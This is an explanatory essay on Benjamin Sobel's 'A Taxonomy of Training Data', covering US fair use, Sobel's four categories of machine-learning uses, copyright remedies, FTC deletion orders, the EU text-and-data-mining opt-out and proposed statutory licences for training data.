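# Benjamin Sobel's "A Taxonomy of Training Data": copyright, machine learning and remedies

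## From fair use to a sorting of uses, 2017 to 2019

"A Taxonomy of Training Data" is a chapter by the American legal scholar Benjamin Sobel about copyright in training data, the texts, images, recordings and other material that machine-learning systems learn from. Sobel posted it in August 2020, while he was a student at Harvard Law School, and Oxford University Press published it the next year in the collection *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*. He then clerked for three federal appeals judges, including Pierre Leval, whose ideas about fair use shaped much of the law that Sobel discusses. He is now an assistant professor, according to the University of Wisconsin Law School's *Benjamin Sobel* profile.

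In the chapter's abstract, Sobel attributes the conflict between AI and copyright to two older features of copyright, that it arises without any action by the author and that almost any text or photograph qualifies for it. He rejects the usual explanation, that copyright lacks an exception for machine learning. He sorts machine learning into four categories and argues that copyright's remedies are a poor fit for the one category copyright should govern, and would better suit some harmful uses that fall outside copyright's purpose.

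The chapter grew out of Sobel's earlier work. His 2017 article "Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis" was the basis for *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Sobel, 2019), a comment to the US Patent and Trademark Office that divided uses of copyrighted works into two kinds.

### What copyright covers

A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, which usually have to be stored on a computer first. Engineers download or scan books, photographs or songs, and each download or scan is a copy. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and prepare derivative works from it, such as a film of a novel. Training on works without permission is therefore presumptively infringement unless some rule excuses it, as Sobel explained in *The Dilemma Of Fair Use And Expressive Machine Learning* (De Geyter, 2017), an interview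 for the news service Intellectual Property Watch.

That presumption applies very widely because protection is automatic. It begins when the author creates the work, without registration, notice or any other formality. Registration still matters in the United States for statutory damages, which a court can award per work without proof of loss. The originality threshold, the minimum creativity a work needs, is also low. In 1903 the Supreme Court protected circus posters because even a very modest piece of art carries something of its maker's personality. In 1951 a federal appeals judge remarked that a copyist whose hand jumped at a clap of thunder might claim copyright in the resulting variation. By that standard, many ordinary emails and snapshots qualify.

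Copyright protects expression, meaning the author's way of putting things, but not facts or ideas. Anyone may take the dates from a biography, for example, but reprinting its chapters requires permission.

An exception or limitation permits a use of expression that copyright would otherwise forbid. European countries mostly list theirs one by one, while American law also has fair use, a general doctrine under which judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. The first and fourth usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether a use is "transformative", a test that Leval proposed in 1990 and the Supreme Court adopted in 1994. A transformative use puts the material to a new purpose or adds something to it, rather than just repackaging it. Under the fourth, judges ask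 whether the use would replace the original in its market.

If no exception applies, the next question is what remedy the owner can get. A property-style remedy, such as an injunction or an order to destroy copies, lets the owner stop the use, so anyone who wants to continue must buy consent at the owner's price. A liability rule permits the use without the owner's consent in return for a set payment. The difference mostly affects the bargaining when one novelist deals with one film studio, but when a dataset has a million authors, the cost of negotiating with each of them can prevent a use that they would all have accepted at a price.

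### The dilemma of 2017

In the 2017 article, Sobel followed the training process from start to finish and found four places where infringement can occur. The clearest is the dataset, because copying works into it infringes the reproduction right unless something excuses the copying. Editing the works beforehand may add a claim over derivative works. Sobel suggested that some engineers copy works anyway because they do not know the law, some count on fair use, and some see no practical way to get licences and hope that nobody catches them.

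During training, the software copies the data again, perhaps thousands of times. Sobel gave these intermediate copies little weight. Many exist so briefly that they may not legally count as copies, and statutory damages are calculated per work, so extra copies of the same work do not increase them.

A trained model can be a copy. In 2016 a master's student trained a model on every frame of *Blade Runner* until it could produce a blurred, silent version of the whole film. Sobel reasoned that a model that always gives back its input resembles a videocassette, which nobody doubts is a copy. This can also happen by accident when a model overfits, meaning it reproduces quirks of its examples instead of learning the general pattern.

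The last concern is the output, which may resemble a protected work too closely. Sobel imagined a model trained on every funk recording except James Brown's. It might still produce something very like a James Brown song, since the whole genre borrowed from him, and courts have no good method for tracing that kind of influence. Sobel largely set outputs aside, partly because in 2017 they were still novelties that replaced nobody's work.

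The legality of the inputs depended on fair use, and the precedents seemed to favor copying by computers. Courts had excused a game developer that copied Sega's software only to learn how to make cartridges run on Sega's console, and search engines that copied photographs to make thumbnails. Scholars call such copying non-expressive use because it draws value from something other than a work's protected expression. Sobel identified two premises behind these rulings. The first is that a machine cannot enjoy a book, so its reading does not count as consumption of the author's expression. The second is that any harm to the author's sales comes from the use of things, such as facts, that the author never owned.

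Sobel's main evidence against the first premise came from Google. Its researchers had trained a language model on BookCorpus, a collection of thousands of ebooks, to make automatic email replies sound more conversational. At least some of the books were unauthorised copies. A company spokesman said romance novels were useful because they expressed the same ideas in many different ways, in richer language than most non-fiction. Sobel considered this explanation close to a definition of what copyright protects.

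Daniel Schönberger, a lawyer at Google who wrote in a personal capacity, took the opposite view. He argued that the model used only the basic building blocks of language, which belong to everyone, and that its output contained no author's expression. Sobel answered that the researchers' own paper described a model that captured style and topic, and that a pattern can be protected expression, as the sequence of events in a play is. He added that unlawful copying of the input remains unlawful even if the output infringes nothing. A person who pirates a novel infringes whether or not she later writes anything like it. This last reply is the hardest to answer because it holds regardless of what the model retained.

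A defender of training can also argue that the copying is productive because it yields a new and useful tool. Sobel replied with the example of a teacher who copies works to broaden his own understanding. The teacher may go on to write fine scholarship, but he still has to pay for what he reads. Sobel gave De Geyter a simpler example, saying that he may not download a pirated album just because listening to it will improve his songwriting. The comparison supports a duty to pay for a copy, but Sobel needed it to support a further fee for learning from that copy, and a teacher who has bought a book may learn from it as much as he likes. Whether training requires such a fee depends on whether the reproductions it involves are themselves excused, which is the point in dispute.

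On the market, Sobel first argued that people already traded in training data. Users of Facebook and Google licensed their posts and pictures to the platforms through the terms of service, and Google had sought permission for "non-display" uses of scanned books in a settlement that a court later rejected. This mattered because lost licence fees can count as market harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. In 1994 an appeals court had ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles although publishers had set up a clearance centre to sell permission.

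Sobel's second argument was that a trained system may compete with the people whose work it learned from. The start-up Jukedeck sold computer-composed tracks to order, by mood, genre and length, for less than the cost of licensing a conventional recording. Sobel did not know what Jukedeck trained on, and used it only to show what was possible. He had no doubt that machines would take over some part of the market for compositions if developers everywhere could train such systems freely on copyrighted recordings.

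So fair use might well fail, and Sobel thought that would be disastrous. An author who registered a work before it was infringed can claim at least $750 for it, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a dataset of a million registered works, the minimum comes to $750 million. One adverse ruling could frighten developers away from the technology or drive them abroad, leaving the field to companies that already hold licensed data.

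He equally disliked the opposite ruling, that training on expression is always fair use. It would let companies take the value of authors' writing without payment and use it to build systems that might take away those authors' livelihoods. Sobel thought this would reverse the doctrine's role. In the disputes of the 1990s, fair use had protected small users against large media companies, but by 2017 the users were large companies and the owners included anyone who had ever written an email. He tentatively suggested paying owners without letting them block the use, either through levies or through courts that award compensation and leave the system running.

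### The two-part division of 2019

Sobel's comment of December 2019 narrows the problem to one subset of AI applications. The Patent and Trademark Office had asked whether existing statutes and case law deal adequately with the bulk copying of works to develop AI, and Sobel answered that they fall short only for that subset. He considered non-expressive uses clearly fair, but thought fair use may not cover what he called "market-encroaching" uses, which take copyrighted expression for a purpose that endangers the market for that same expression.

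For the first half he relied on two appeals rulings. One was *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision written by Leval. Authors had sued over Google Books, for which Google scanned more than 20 million library books without asking the copyright owners. The public could search the collection for a word, see how often it appeared in each book, and read up to three snippets of about an eighth of a page each. The court held that the purpose was highly transformative because the service gave information about books and did not replace them. For example, it said, a reader interested in Einstein's theories can skip a book that mentions "Einstein" 39 times if a snippet shows that Einstein is the author's cat. The court added that an author has no exclusive right to supply this kind of information about her work.

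The court accepted that the service might cause authors "some loss of sales", a phrase quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*. A reader who wants a single date, for example, may find it in a snippet and never buy the biography. But the author loses that sale over a fact, and copyright does not protect facts. On this reasoning, the fourth factor covers only the public's interest in the protected part of a work.

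In 2017 Sobel had found that rule less settled than it looks. Leval counted it in Google's favour that the service showed no snippets from dictionaries and cookbooks, whose buyers often want only facts. If only protected expression counts, withholding those snippets should not matter. Higher courts had also twice reversed rulings based on similar reasoning, including one Leval wrote as a trial judge.

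The other ruling concerned Turnitin, a service that detects plagiarism by comparing students' papers with a large archive. Four high-school students sued because it stored their papers without their consent. Judge Traxler (2009), in *A. V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, held that the archiving was fair use, although Turnitin kept whole works, unaltered and for profit, because the comparison had nothing to do with their creative content. The students argued that an archived paper is harder to sell to another student who wants to hand it in. Traxler agreed that this was possible but held that it made no difference, because copyright does not protect against a use that reduces demand for a work without supplying a substitute, as a harsh review of a novel does.

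Sobel had no ruling to cite on market-encroaching uses, so he worked through the example of a system that trains on copyrighted songs to compose new ones. On the first fair use factor, the system succeeds only so far as it has learned to identify and reproduce what makes the songs appealing. Its value therefore comes from their expression, and its developer cannot rely on the argument that succeeded for Google Books. A use with an expressive purpose can still be transformative (parody is expressive and often fair), but the developer needs some other justification. On the fourth factor, generated music would probably be cheaper to license than music written by people. It could lower demand for the songs in the training data and push composers out of "stock" and background music.

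Sobel compared this with a program that analyses a book and reports that it is probably plagiarised. The book's sales may collapse, and its author may lose more than any composer loses to cheap background music. That loss still does not count against fair use, because what matters at this step is how the harm comes about, regardless of its size. Buyers leave because they have learned something about the book, and copyright never gave the author control over that. The composer's customers, by contrast, leave because they can get the same kind of enjoyment from a system that acquired its skill by copying the composer's work.

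The argument is weakest in its use of the word "same". A generated track may share a mood and genre with the songs used to train the model without sharing a protected melody with any of them. A human composer could freely write and sell that track. Sobel treated the lost demand as harm to the market for the original expression, but a judge who follows Leval's narrow reading could call it ordinary competition. The comment does not address that objection.

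The division also has gaps. It sets non-expressive uses against market-encroaching ones, so it has no place for an expressive use that threatens nobody's sales, although De Geyter's interview shows that Sobel expected fair use to cover academic research and some artistic projects. It also omits material that can be used without relying on fair use. A music generator trained only on songs out of copyright, or on recordings licensed through a platform's terms of service, could put the same composers out of work without infringing. A use can also do damage without harming any author. Sobel noted that facial recognition, which he classed as non-expressive, might need regulation by some law other than copyright.

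Even when the comment assigns a use to copyright, that does not settle what should follow. Sobel complained that under fair use, a market-encroaching use is either prohibited entirely or permitted free of charge, and that nobody can tell which until courts decide the leading cases. Licences could in principle offer a middle course, but the value of a single work as data is hard to assess, and a right to refuse makes most individual deals too expensive to negotiate. He asked American policymakers to encourage uses that are both authorised and paid for, but did not say who would set the price or how the money would reach the authors.

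## Four categories and the mismatch of remedies, 2020 to 2021

The chapter appeared eight months after the comment to the Patent and Trademark Office. In it, Sobel argued that automatic protection and a low originality threshold, combined with current technology that turns routine activities into acts of authorship, matter more than any missing exception. An exception deals only with copyrights that already exist, so Sobel wanted reform to reach the rules that decide, at the outset, who owns a copyright and how far it extends.

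### How a snapshot becomes a copyrighted work

For example, a woman photographs a friend at a birthday party with her phone. She chooses where to stand and when to press the button, and American courts usually treat such choices as enough for originality. The phone stores the image, which meets the requirement that a work exist in a lasting form. She owns a copyright that will last for her life plus 70 years, although she has filed nothing and has probably never thought about it. She posts the picture, and a developer's software downloads it along with millions of others. The developer has copied a protected work and needs a licence or an exception, just as if a professional studio had taken the picture.

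The American rule on photographs comes from *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a professional studio portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, draperies and light. Few people take pictures that way now, but Adian (2022), in *Merging Photography's Copyright*, found that lower courts had read the case so generously that nearly every litigated photograph qualified for copyright. She put the year's output at more than a trillion photographs, or nearly three billion a day. Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, counted tens of billions of new copyrighted works of all kinds each day, most of them worthless. They added that owners who want to give up a copyright have no clear way to do so.

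Before 1978, American law required formalities such as a copyright notice, and a work published without a notice generally entered the public domain at once. If that rule still applied and posting counted as publication, anyone could copy the party photograph, and the developer would not need an exception to use it.

Sobel's diagnosis explains the number of owners better than it explains the money at stake. In the United States, registration already serves some of the purpose of the old formalities, since the woman at the party cannot claim statutory damages for copying that began before she registered. The large claims come from works whose owners do register, and Lemley and Casey noted that these include most copyrighted books and songs and many commercial photographs. Publishers and record companies would comply with almost any formality. A notice requirement would therefore free the snapshots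 but change little in the dispute over novels and recordings. It would still help a developer who wants to pay, because most photographs online carry no information about who owns them.

No country can make this change entirely by itself, because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, bars its members from imposing formalities on foreign authors. Mezei (2021), in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, therefore read Sobel's chapter as a proposal to reshape copyright internationally.

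### The four categories

Within the system as it stands, Sobel sorted machine learning into four categories.

- Public-domain training data is material that nobody owns, because its copyright has expired or never existed. Copyright gives no one a say over training on it. Much of it is old, and Lemley and Casey joked that a text generator confined to it would write "thous" and "dosts".
- Licensed training data is material whose owners have agreed to the use. The remaining copyright question is whether the licence is good. A company that buys a dataset in good faith still infringes if the seller lacked the rights to some of the photographs, and an old licence may not extend to training.
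- Market-encroaching uses carry over from the 2019 comment. They are unlicensed uses that exploit a work's expression in a way that endangers its market. In Sobel's view, these are the only uses that copyright can regulate.
- Non-market-encroaching uses are the other unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, such as extracting facts from them. Sobel wanted the law to state clearly that they do not infringe.

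This scheme repairs the two-part division of 2019. It covers developers who do not need fair use at all, and its last category, as worded, is broad enough to include an expressive use that displaces no sales. Sobel described the scheme as sorting by the qualities of the training data, but market-encroaching and non-market-encroaching uses may involve exactly the same data and differ in what the developer does with it. A dataset that is harmless in one project can therefore become a copyright problem in the next, and a general-purpose model may serve both kinds of purpose at once.

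### One collection of portraits, two systems

This example, which is not Sobel's own, shows how the categories work. A company downloads a million portraits from photographers' websites without asking. One team uses them to train a face recogniser, and another uses them to train an image generator whose business portraits the company sells. The table shows which category each system falls into, and which it would fall into if the company had bought licences or used only portraits out of copyright.

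| Status of the portraits | Face recogniser | Portrait generator |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted, no licence | Non-market-encroaching use | Market-encroaching use |
| Copyrighted, licensed | Licensed training data | Licensed training data |
| Out of copyright | Public-domain training data | Public-domain training data |

A face recogniser converts each face into a set of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar results. In the 2019 comment, Sobel explained that this takes nothing that belongs to the photographer, because copyright protects what originates in an act of authorship. The photographer chose the lens, the light and the moment, but did not create the geometry of the sitter's face, such as the distance between the eyes. Lemley and Casey similarly wrote that the technology's developers want to know what a person looks like in various lights, with and without a hat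 or a beard, and have no interest in how well anyone composed the picture.

The generator does depend on the photographer's choices. Its customers want flattering light and a good pose, and it learned what those look like from the work of photographers who sell them. Some of those photographers will lose work to it, but a court could call that ordinary competition, as with generated music.

If the company buys licences or switches to old portraits, neither project has a copyright problem, but little else changes. The generator still takes customers from living photographers, although licence fees may partly compensate some of them. The recogniser still identifies people who never agreed to it. IBM faced a similar situation when it collected photographs that their owners had released under Creative Commons licences, a standard form of advance permission. According to Lemley and Casey, its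 engineers wanted a more varied set of faces to reduce bias, and the press attacked the project anyway. The licences gave IBM permission from the photographers but not from the people in the pictures, who normally own no copyright in a portrait unless they took it themselves.

### The argument about remedies

Sobel's claim that copyright's remedies are a mismatch for machine learning can be set out as three premises:

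1. Copyright can properly regulate only market-encroaching uses.
2. Those uses call for payment across countless works, and a right to forbid gets in the way of payment.
3. A right to forbid suits certain harmful uses, such as surveillance, which lie outside copyright's purpose.

Copyright therefore offers its most drastic remedies where they do the least good, which Sobel called a paradox. He regarded market-encroaching uses as a narrow subset of AI applications that excludes many of the most socially harmful uses of copyrighted material.

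Levendowski (2022) disagreed that surveillance lies beyond copyright's proper reach. *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law* argued that copyright could curtail face surveillance without action by companies or Congress. Some face surveillance companies claim to be transformative search engines, but Levendowski thought they were more like private subscription services, whose copying courts rarely accept as fair use. She also argued that scraping profile pictures harms a real licensing market, which grows as companies and researchers turn away from scraped photographs.

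Sobel's point about facial geometry does not defeat all of this. A surveillance company uses photographs to train the recogniser, and it also searches them for matches. When the service shows a police officer the matching profile picture, it reproduces the whole photograph, including everything the photographer contributed. The licensing argument is less secure. Lemley and Casey pointed out that such arguments tend to be circular, because an owner has lost a fee only if the user owed one, which is what the court has to decide. But Sobel is not well placed to dismiss the licensing argument, because in 2017 he relied on an existing trade in training data himself.

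Even if Levendowski's argument would win in court, it shows how poorly copyright's remedy fits the harm of surveillance. If the injury is a lost fee, the photographer, or a platform with the right to license her pictures, can sell permission, and the surveillance then continues lawfully. A woman who took her own profile picture could refuse to sell, but a friend who appears in it could not. Copyright can also do little about photographs that the authorities already hold. Above the Law cited a Georgetown report that found more than 117 million adults in a "virtual, perpetual lineup" open to law enforcement. Many of those pictures came from driver's licences.

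The case for using copyright anyway is that it is available. When the public learned that Clearview AI had gathered more than three billion photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service it licensed to police, the law professor Tim Wu called for a copyright class action. Several European countries fined Clearview millions under their data protection laws, but the fines did not stop it from profiting from the data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Clearview AI Is Deploying a California Law Meant to Protect Activists*. Sobel's premise is about the purpose of copyright, so weak privacy protection does not refute it, but someone who accepts the premise may be giving up the only available remedy.

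### "Fair Learning" and the case for free use

Lemley and Casey agreed with Sobel that copyright is the wrong tool against such abuses. They feared that restricting data would make some of them worse, because a recognition system trained on few examples from a small racial group makes more mistakes about its members. They also agreed that nobody can license a large dataset one work at a time but, unlike Sobel, concluded that training should generally be fair use. They argued that if owners can refuse and developers cannot find them all, the owners will not get paid and the public will not get the technology. In their view, only companies such as Google and Facebook, which had already gathered the data for other purposes, could compete.

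Under Lemley and Casey's principle of fair learning, copying is presumptively fair if its purpose is to reach the unprotected parts of a work, such as facts, ideas or the way words follow one another in conversation. A person can take those from a book by reading it, which copyright does not control, but a machine has to copy the whole book. Lemley and Casey thought that technical detail should not give the copyright owner control over things that belong to the public.

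They were less sure about systems that train on expression to produce more of it. They thought the fair use question should become much tougher for a generator that writes songs in the style of Ariana Grande, since its output competes in her market. Even then, they suggested, a court might allow the training and object only to the output.

The two sides disagree mainly about market-encroaching uses, and about how many systems belong in that category. Lemley and Casey treated a program that learns to write sentences as learning ordinary grammar rather than anyone's particular phrasing. Sobel thought Google was taking expression when it trained on romance novels. Under Lemley and Casey's principle, companies could usually do that kind of training without paying, while Sobel would want the novelists paid.

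The argument that training data should be free because nobody can license it also assumes that owners cannot be paid without first being asked. Lemley and Casey mentioned arrangements that come close to paying owners without asking them, including compulsory licences set by Congress and the societies ASCAP and BMI, which license songs in bulk. They expected a long wait before anything similar covered training data. They also cited a proposal by Lemley and Philip Weiser to deny injunctions and reform damages where a remedy would reach beyond what the law protects. Judges can already refuse an injunction, but reforming damages would take an act of Congress because the statute sets a minimum for each registered work.

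Sobel's second premise is weaker for some kinds of work than for others, because the obstacle to payment is the number of owners, and that number varies. Ownership of books and music is more concentrated than ownership of photographs, as Lemley and Casey observed, though it is still spread across millions of authors and artists. A developer of a song generator could license much of the popular repertoire from a few large record companies and music publishers, which can sell permission because they have a right to refuse it. That right obstructs payment far more for snapshots and social media posts, whose owners mostly have no market to lose. The premise is therefore least convincing for music, which was Sobel's main example of market encroachment.

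Concentrated owners have nonetheless struggled to get courts to forbid the use of their works. Music publishers led by Concord asked a California court for a preliminary injunction over Anthropic's Claude model, and Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, partly because the proposed order's scope was too vague. Li (2025), in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, blamed the lack of clear and manageable terms rather than the technology for making a model "unlearn" material. The ruling concerned only temporary relief, so a court could still grant a better-drafted order after a trial.

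### When destroying a model is proportionate

Sobel's third premise, that a harmful use may deserve a complete stop, has now been tested outside copyright. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had obtained unlawfully and any work product derived from that data, including algorithms. In 2021 it applied the same remedy to Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC acted because Everalbum had deceived its customers, so it did not have to ask who owned the copyright in the pictures. The remedy was close to what Sobel thought appropriate for face recognition, since it was as drastic as an injunction but came from a law meant to protect the people involved.

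Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, thought the FTC's orders up to then had been plausibly reasonable, but warned that their wording, which covers anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, could produce grossly disproportionate penalties. He called this a "no bad bytes" rule, because the company must delete the entire model if any fraction of the dataset was unlawful. Nobody has to show that this fraction made the model more valuable or caused any harm, or that the company knew about it. Officials often describe the remedy as a kind of disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers hand over their gains. Wilf-Townsend objected that courts limit disgorgement to gains that the wrongdoing caused.

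He also worried about how private litigants would use the remedy. A claim that would otherwise settle for a small sum threatens the whole company if losing means destroying its most valuable asset. Instead of an automatic rule, he proposed that courts consider how culpable the defendant was, how much deletion would burden the defendant and third parties compared with the harm to the plaintiff, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

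In the portrait example, these factors mostly support Sobel's contrast. Suppose that 50 of the generator's million training portraits are unlicensed. Deleting the generator would destroy a system that barely depends on those 50, while paying their owners would repair the harm. If instead a company deceives a million people into supplying pictures for a recogniser that will track them, the whole system is built from unlawful data and its use causes the harm, so deletion is much easier to defend.

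The factors also don't follow the boundaries between Sobel's categories. If only 50 of the recogniser's portraits were unlawful, deletion would be as hard to justify on that ground as it was for the generator, however dangerous the recogniser might be. Even after a deletion, the company could train a new recogniser on licensed or public-domain portraits and use it the same way. A deletion order depends on the company having obtained or used its data wrongfully. If the objection is to tracking people, the law has to restrict tracking, whatever the training data was.

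### Privacy and copyright in disputes over scraping

Assigning surveillance to privacy law and market encroachment to copyright is harder when a company can move between the two. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, argued that the boundary between the two fields has blurred so far that companies can exploit it. OpenAI has maintained that its training data was public and therefore free of copyright and privacy restrictions, but it has also declined to disclose the data, calling it proprietary and confidential. When *The New York Times* and other publishers sued for infringement and asked for records of ChatGPT's outputs to users, OpenAI objected that keeping all of them would conflict with privacy laws around the world. A company may make that objection in good faith, but Solow-Niederman's point was that OpenAI could invoke its users' privacy in court even though its own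 scraping had intruded on other people's privacy.

She listed Sobel's 2021 article on web scraping among recent works that argue against linking copyright and privacy, and the chapter similarly keeps them apart. Her account does not show that this is a mistake. If anything, stating clearly what each law is for would make it easier to notice when a company switches between them. But she also described two ways of getting data that can satisfy copyright while leaving privacy concerns largely unaddressed. A company can "buy" the data from another business, bypassing the individuals concerned, or "ask" for it through terms of service and privacy policies broad enough to cover almost anything. Both methods favour companies that already have money or users.

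Either method would work for the portraits. A photo-sharing site could amend its terms so that photographers license their uploads for machine learning, then sell the collection to a developer of facial recognition software. The photographers would have consented, at least on paper, and the portraits would count as licensed training data, but the people pictured would have no part in the transaction.

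## Opt-outs and payment, 2019 to 2026

A company in the European Union may be able to use the portraits without buying them or rewriting any terms of service. The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market requires member states to permit copying for text and data mining (TDM). It defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations.

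### Who may mine, and on what condition

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone else, including companies, for any work they can lawfully access, but owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for online material includes machine-readable means. The usual tool is a robots.txt file, in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) should not visit.

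A university building a face recogniser for research may therefore copy any portrait it can lawfully access, but a company needs a licence for portraits whose owners have reserved their rights.

Text and data miners had less legal certainty before 2019. An older EU exception for temporary copies covered some of their work, but according to Bersh (2024), in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, many uses fell outside it, and most other exceptions were optional for member states. *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU*, a Wolters Kluwer blog commentary, notes that the European Commission's original proposal did not contain Article 4. Lawmakers added it in the final stages, before today's generators existed, without a solid assessment of how it would affect generative AI or authors' pay.

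### The opt-out as a formality

In his December 2019 comment to the Patent and Trademark Office, Sobel wrote that the opt-out might be both too broad and too narrow. It would be too broad if owners could use it to stop non-expressive uses. A newspaper that reserved its rights could then stop a company from counting how often each politician's name appears in its articles, although those counts are facts. The opt-out might be too narrow because owners could only withhold their works entirely or let data miners use them for free.

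Sobel also could not tell whether the EU's definition of mining included market-encroaching uses. He found a 2018 Japanese amendment clearer on this point. It permits the use of works in data processing where the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or emotions they express, and Sobel took this to exclude systems that exploit expression.

Eight months later, in the chapter, Sobel called the European exception a positive development. He now suggested that it was better understood as a formality, because owners have to act to keep their works out of training datasets. It therefore dealt with one of the root causes he had identified, the automatic protection of works whose owners never asked for it. The woman who photographed her friend at a party still owns the copyright in the picture, but she cannot stop a company from mining it unless she reserves her rights. She loses much less than she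 would have under the old American notice rule, since she can still sue someone who prints her picture on a calendar.

Both of the 2019 objections still apply under this reading. The newspaper's reservation still blocks the company that wants to count names, although fewer harmless uses are blocked now that owners who have not reserved their rights cannot prevent them. An owner who wants payment is not much better off either. The comment slightly overstated this problem, since an owner who reserves her rights can then sell a licence, but Sobel had already explained why most individual licences cost too much to negotiate.

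Sobel did not present the exception as a complete answer. As a next step, the chapter proposes two kinds of rules, one for each objection. The first would state clearly that non-market-encroaching uses do not infringe, which would free the name counter from the opt-out. The second would make paid market-encroaching uses easier, which would give owners an alternative to refusing or giving their work away.

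Until those rules exist, the opt-out formality and Sobel's categories can lead to opposite results. The opt-out depends on whether the owner acted, while Sobel cared about whether the use threatens the owner's market. A novelist who never heard of the opt-out gets nothing from a text generator that competes with her, while someone who owns worthless snapshots can opt out and block a project that harms nobody.

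### The Berne objection

The more convincing Sobel's reading is, the more it exposes Article 4 to a legal challenge. Bersh argued that the EU breaks Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, which bans formalities, by making creators opt into protection that should be automatic. She also argued that the EU breaks the three-step test in Article 9(2), which permits exceptions to the reproduction right only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

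In *Copyright Data Improvement for AI Licensing*, Senftleben, who directs the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, took a more relaxed view of the ban on formalities. He wants owners who opt out to supply standardised details of their works, which the EU would pool in a central repository so that developers could find the people they have to pay. He concluded that the ban "need not thwart" this plan. His model is the US Music Modernization Act of 2018, which set up a single licensing body for music. That body built a comprehensive database of rights with help from Apple and Spotify. A European attempt at a global music database began in 2008 and collapsed in 2014. Photography is harder still, because the average picture earns so little that smaller suppliers cannot afford to document their collections.

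Senftleben's conclusion is about using the opt-out to gather data, so it is not a full defence of Article 4. A fuller defence would start from Berne, which allows exceptions with no opt-out if they pass the three-step test. If a country may remove the right to forbid mining, then letting owners recover it with a short notice gives them more than Berne requires.

The weak point is the assumption that a complete exception would pass the test. Such an exception very probably would pass for the company that counts names, since the count replaces nobody's article, but this is much less certain for a song generator. If an exception for the generator passes only because songwriters can opt out, their protection depends on a formality and Bersh's objection holds. The Berne argument is therefore strongest against the market-encroaching uses for which Sobel wanted authors paid.

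### What counts as a reservation

A formality only works if owners can tell how to comply with it and users can tell whether owners have complied. The higher regional court in Hamburg had to decide what counts as compliance in the photographer Robert Kneschke's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large dataset of images and captions used to train AI models. LAION had copied his photographs so that it could use an already trained model to check whether their captions described them correctly.

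The lower court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. It suggested in passing that Article 4 would not have helped LAION, because the website that published the photographs reserved its rights in its terms and conditions, and language models can read ordinary prose. On appeal, in December 2025, the higher court held that both exceptions covered the copying. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that the judges required a reservation that software can capture, interpret and act on by automatically leaving the material out. The court assessed the website's terms against the technology of the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copies, and found that they failed. The terms did not mention data mining by name, so a program would have had to work out whether they excluded it.

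Paul Keller, who wrote the analysis, doubted that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. The same sentence on the same website may therefore have been useless one year and valid a few years later. Under the old American rule, an author could check whether her book carried a notice, but the validity of a plain-language reservation depends on what other people's software can do. Courts elsewhere have also applied different standards. In 2024, a Dutch court required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, while in 2025 a Danish court accepted a prohibition in a website's published data policy. Neither case concerned AI training.

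Robots.txt gives a clearer signal, but only people who control a website can use it. The law firm Garrigues pointed out that it doesn't cover works that circulate through marketplaces, social networks or email. The woman with the party photograph cannot edit her social network's robots.txt file. That hardly matters on Sobel's view, since she has no market to lose, but an illustrator who sells through an online marketplace cannot edit that site's file either and does have a market to lose.

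A shared technical vocabulary would help, since an owner may want to appear in search results while refusing to supply training data. According to Open Future, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had largely stalled by late 2025. Its draft defined two terms, and the group had not reached consensus on either. Meanwhile, the network company Cloudflare and a group of mostly American publishers had issued their own vocabularies. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to respect a joint robots.txt signal against training.

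### Paying owners without asking them

Even if an opt-out worked perfectly, the developer would lose the material and the owner would earn nothing by withholding it, a result Wolters Kluwer's commentary calls "lose-lose". A licence can follow, but developers will mostly negotiate with the owners of large catalogues, so smaller owners get left out and the systems learn less from minority languages and cultures. The proposed remedy is to let developers train without permission and charge them a levy, which collecting societies would distribute to authors and other owners.

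Sobel had considered the same remedy. In Part III of his 2017 article, he surveys levies, then changes in legal doctrine and more ambitious reforms he calls "moonshots". In that part's last heading, he warns that copyright is "no silver bullet".

A statutory licence is a liability rule, so anyone who pays the set rate may use a work without negotiating with its owner. A levy does not have to be tied to particular works. For example, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 makes manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay a percentage of the price into a fund for the music industry, and in return bars infringement suits over consumers' non-commercial copying on those machines.

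A statutory licence could make it possible to license training data when individual negotiations would be too expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer wants a million photographs, each from a different owner. Each picture is worth €5 to the developer, and each owner would accept €2, but finding and negotiating with each owner costs €30. Negotiations alone would cost €30 million for pictures worth €5 million, so no deal happens. Under a statutory licence at €3 per picture, the developer pays €3 million. If the collecting society keeps a tenth for its costs, each owner receives €2.70.

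An agency that owns 200,000 of the pictures does not need the statutory licence, because those pictures are worth €1 million to the developer and one negotiation might cost €50,000. An opt-out can therefore serve an agency well but do nothing for a photographer working alone.

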